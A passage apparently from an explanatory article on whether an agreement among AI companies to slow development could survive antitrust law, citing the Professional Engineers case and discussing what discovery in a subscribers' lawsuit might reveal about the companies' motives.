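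A safety motive might not protect such an agreement under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Agreements about timing are particularly vulnerable to that reasoning. Even so, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for AI companies, though they welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026).

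The suit could also produce better evidence of the companies' motives than their public statements. If it survives a motion to dismiss, the subscribers can demand internal emails and question executives under oath about why they supported a slowdown. The emails and testimony might show whether a company weighed the damages it could owe for an accident against what it would lose by falling behind, although its lawyers' advice on this would probably remain confidential.
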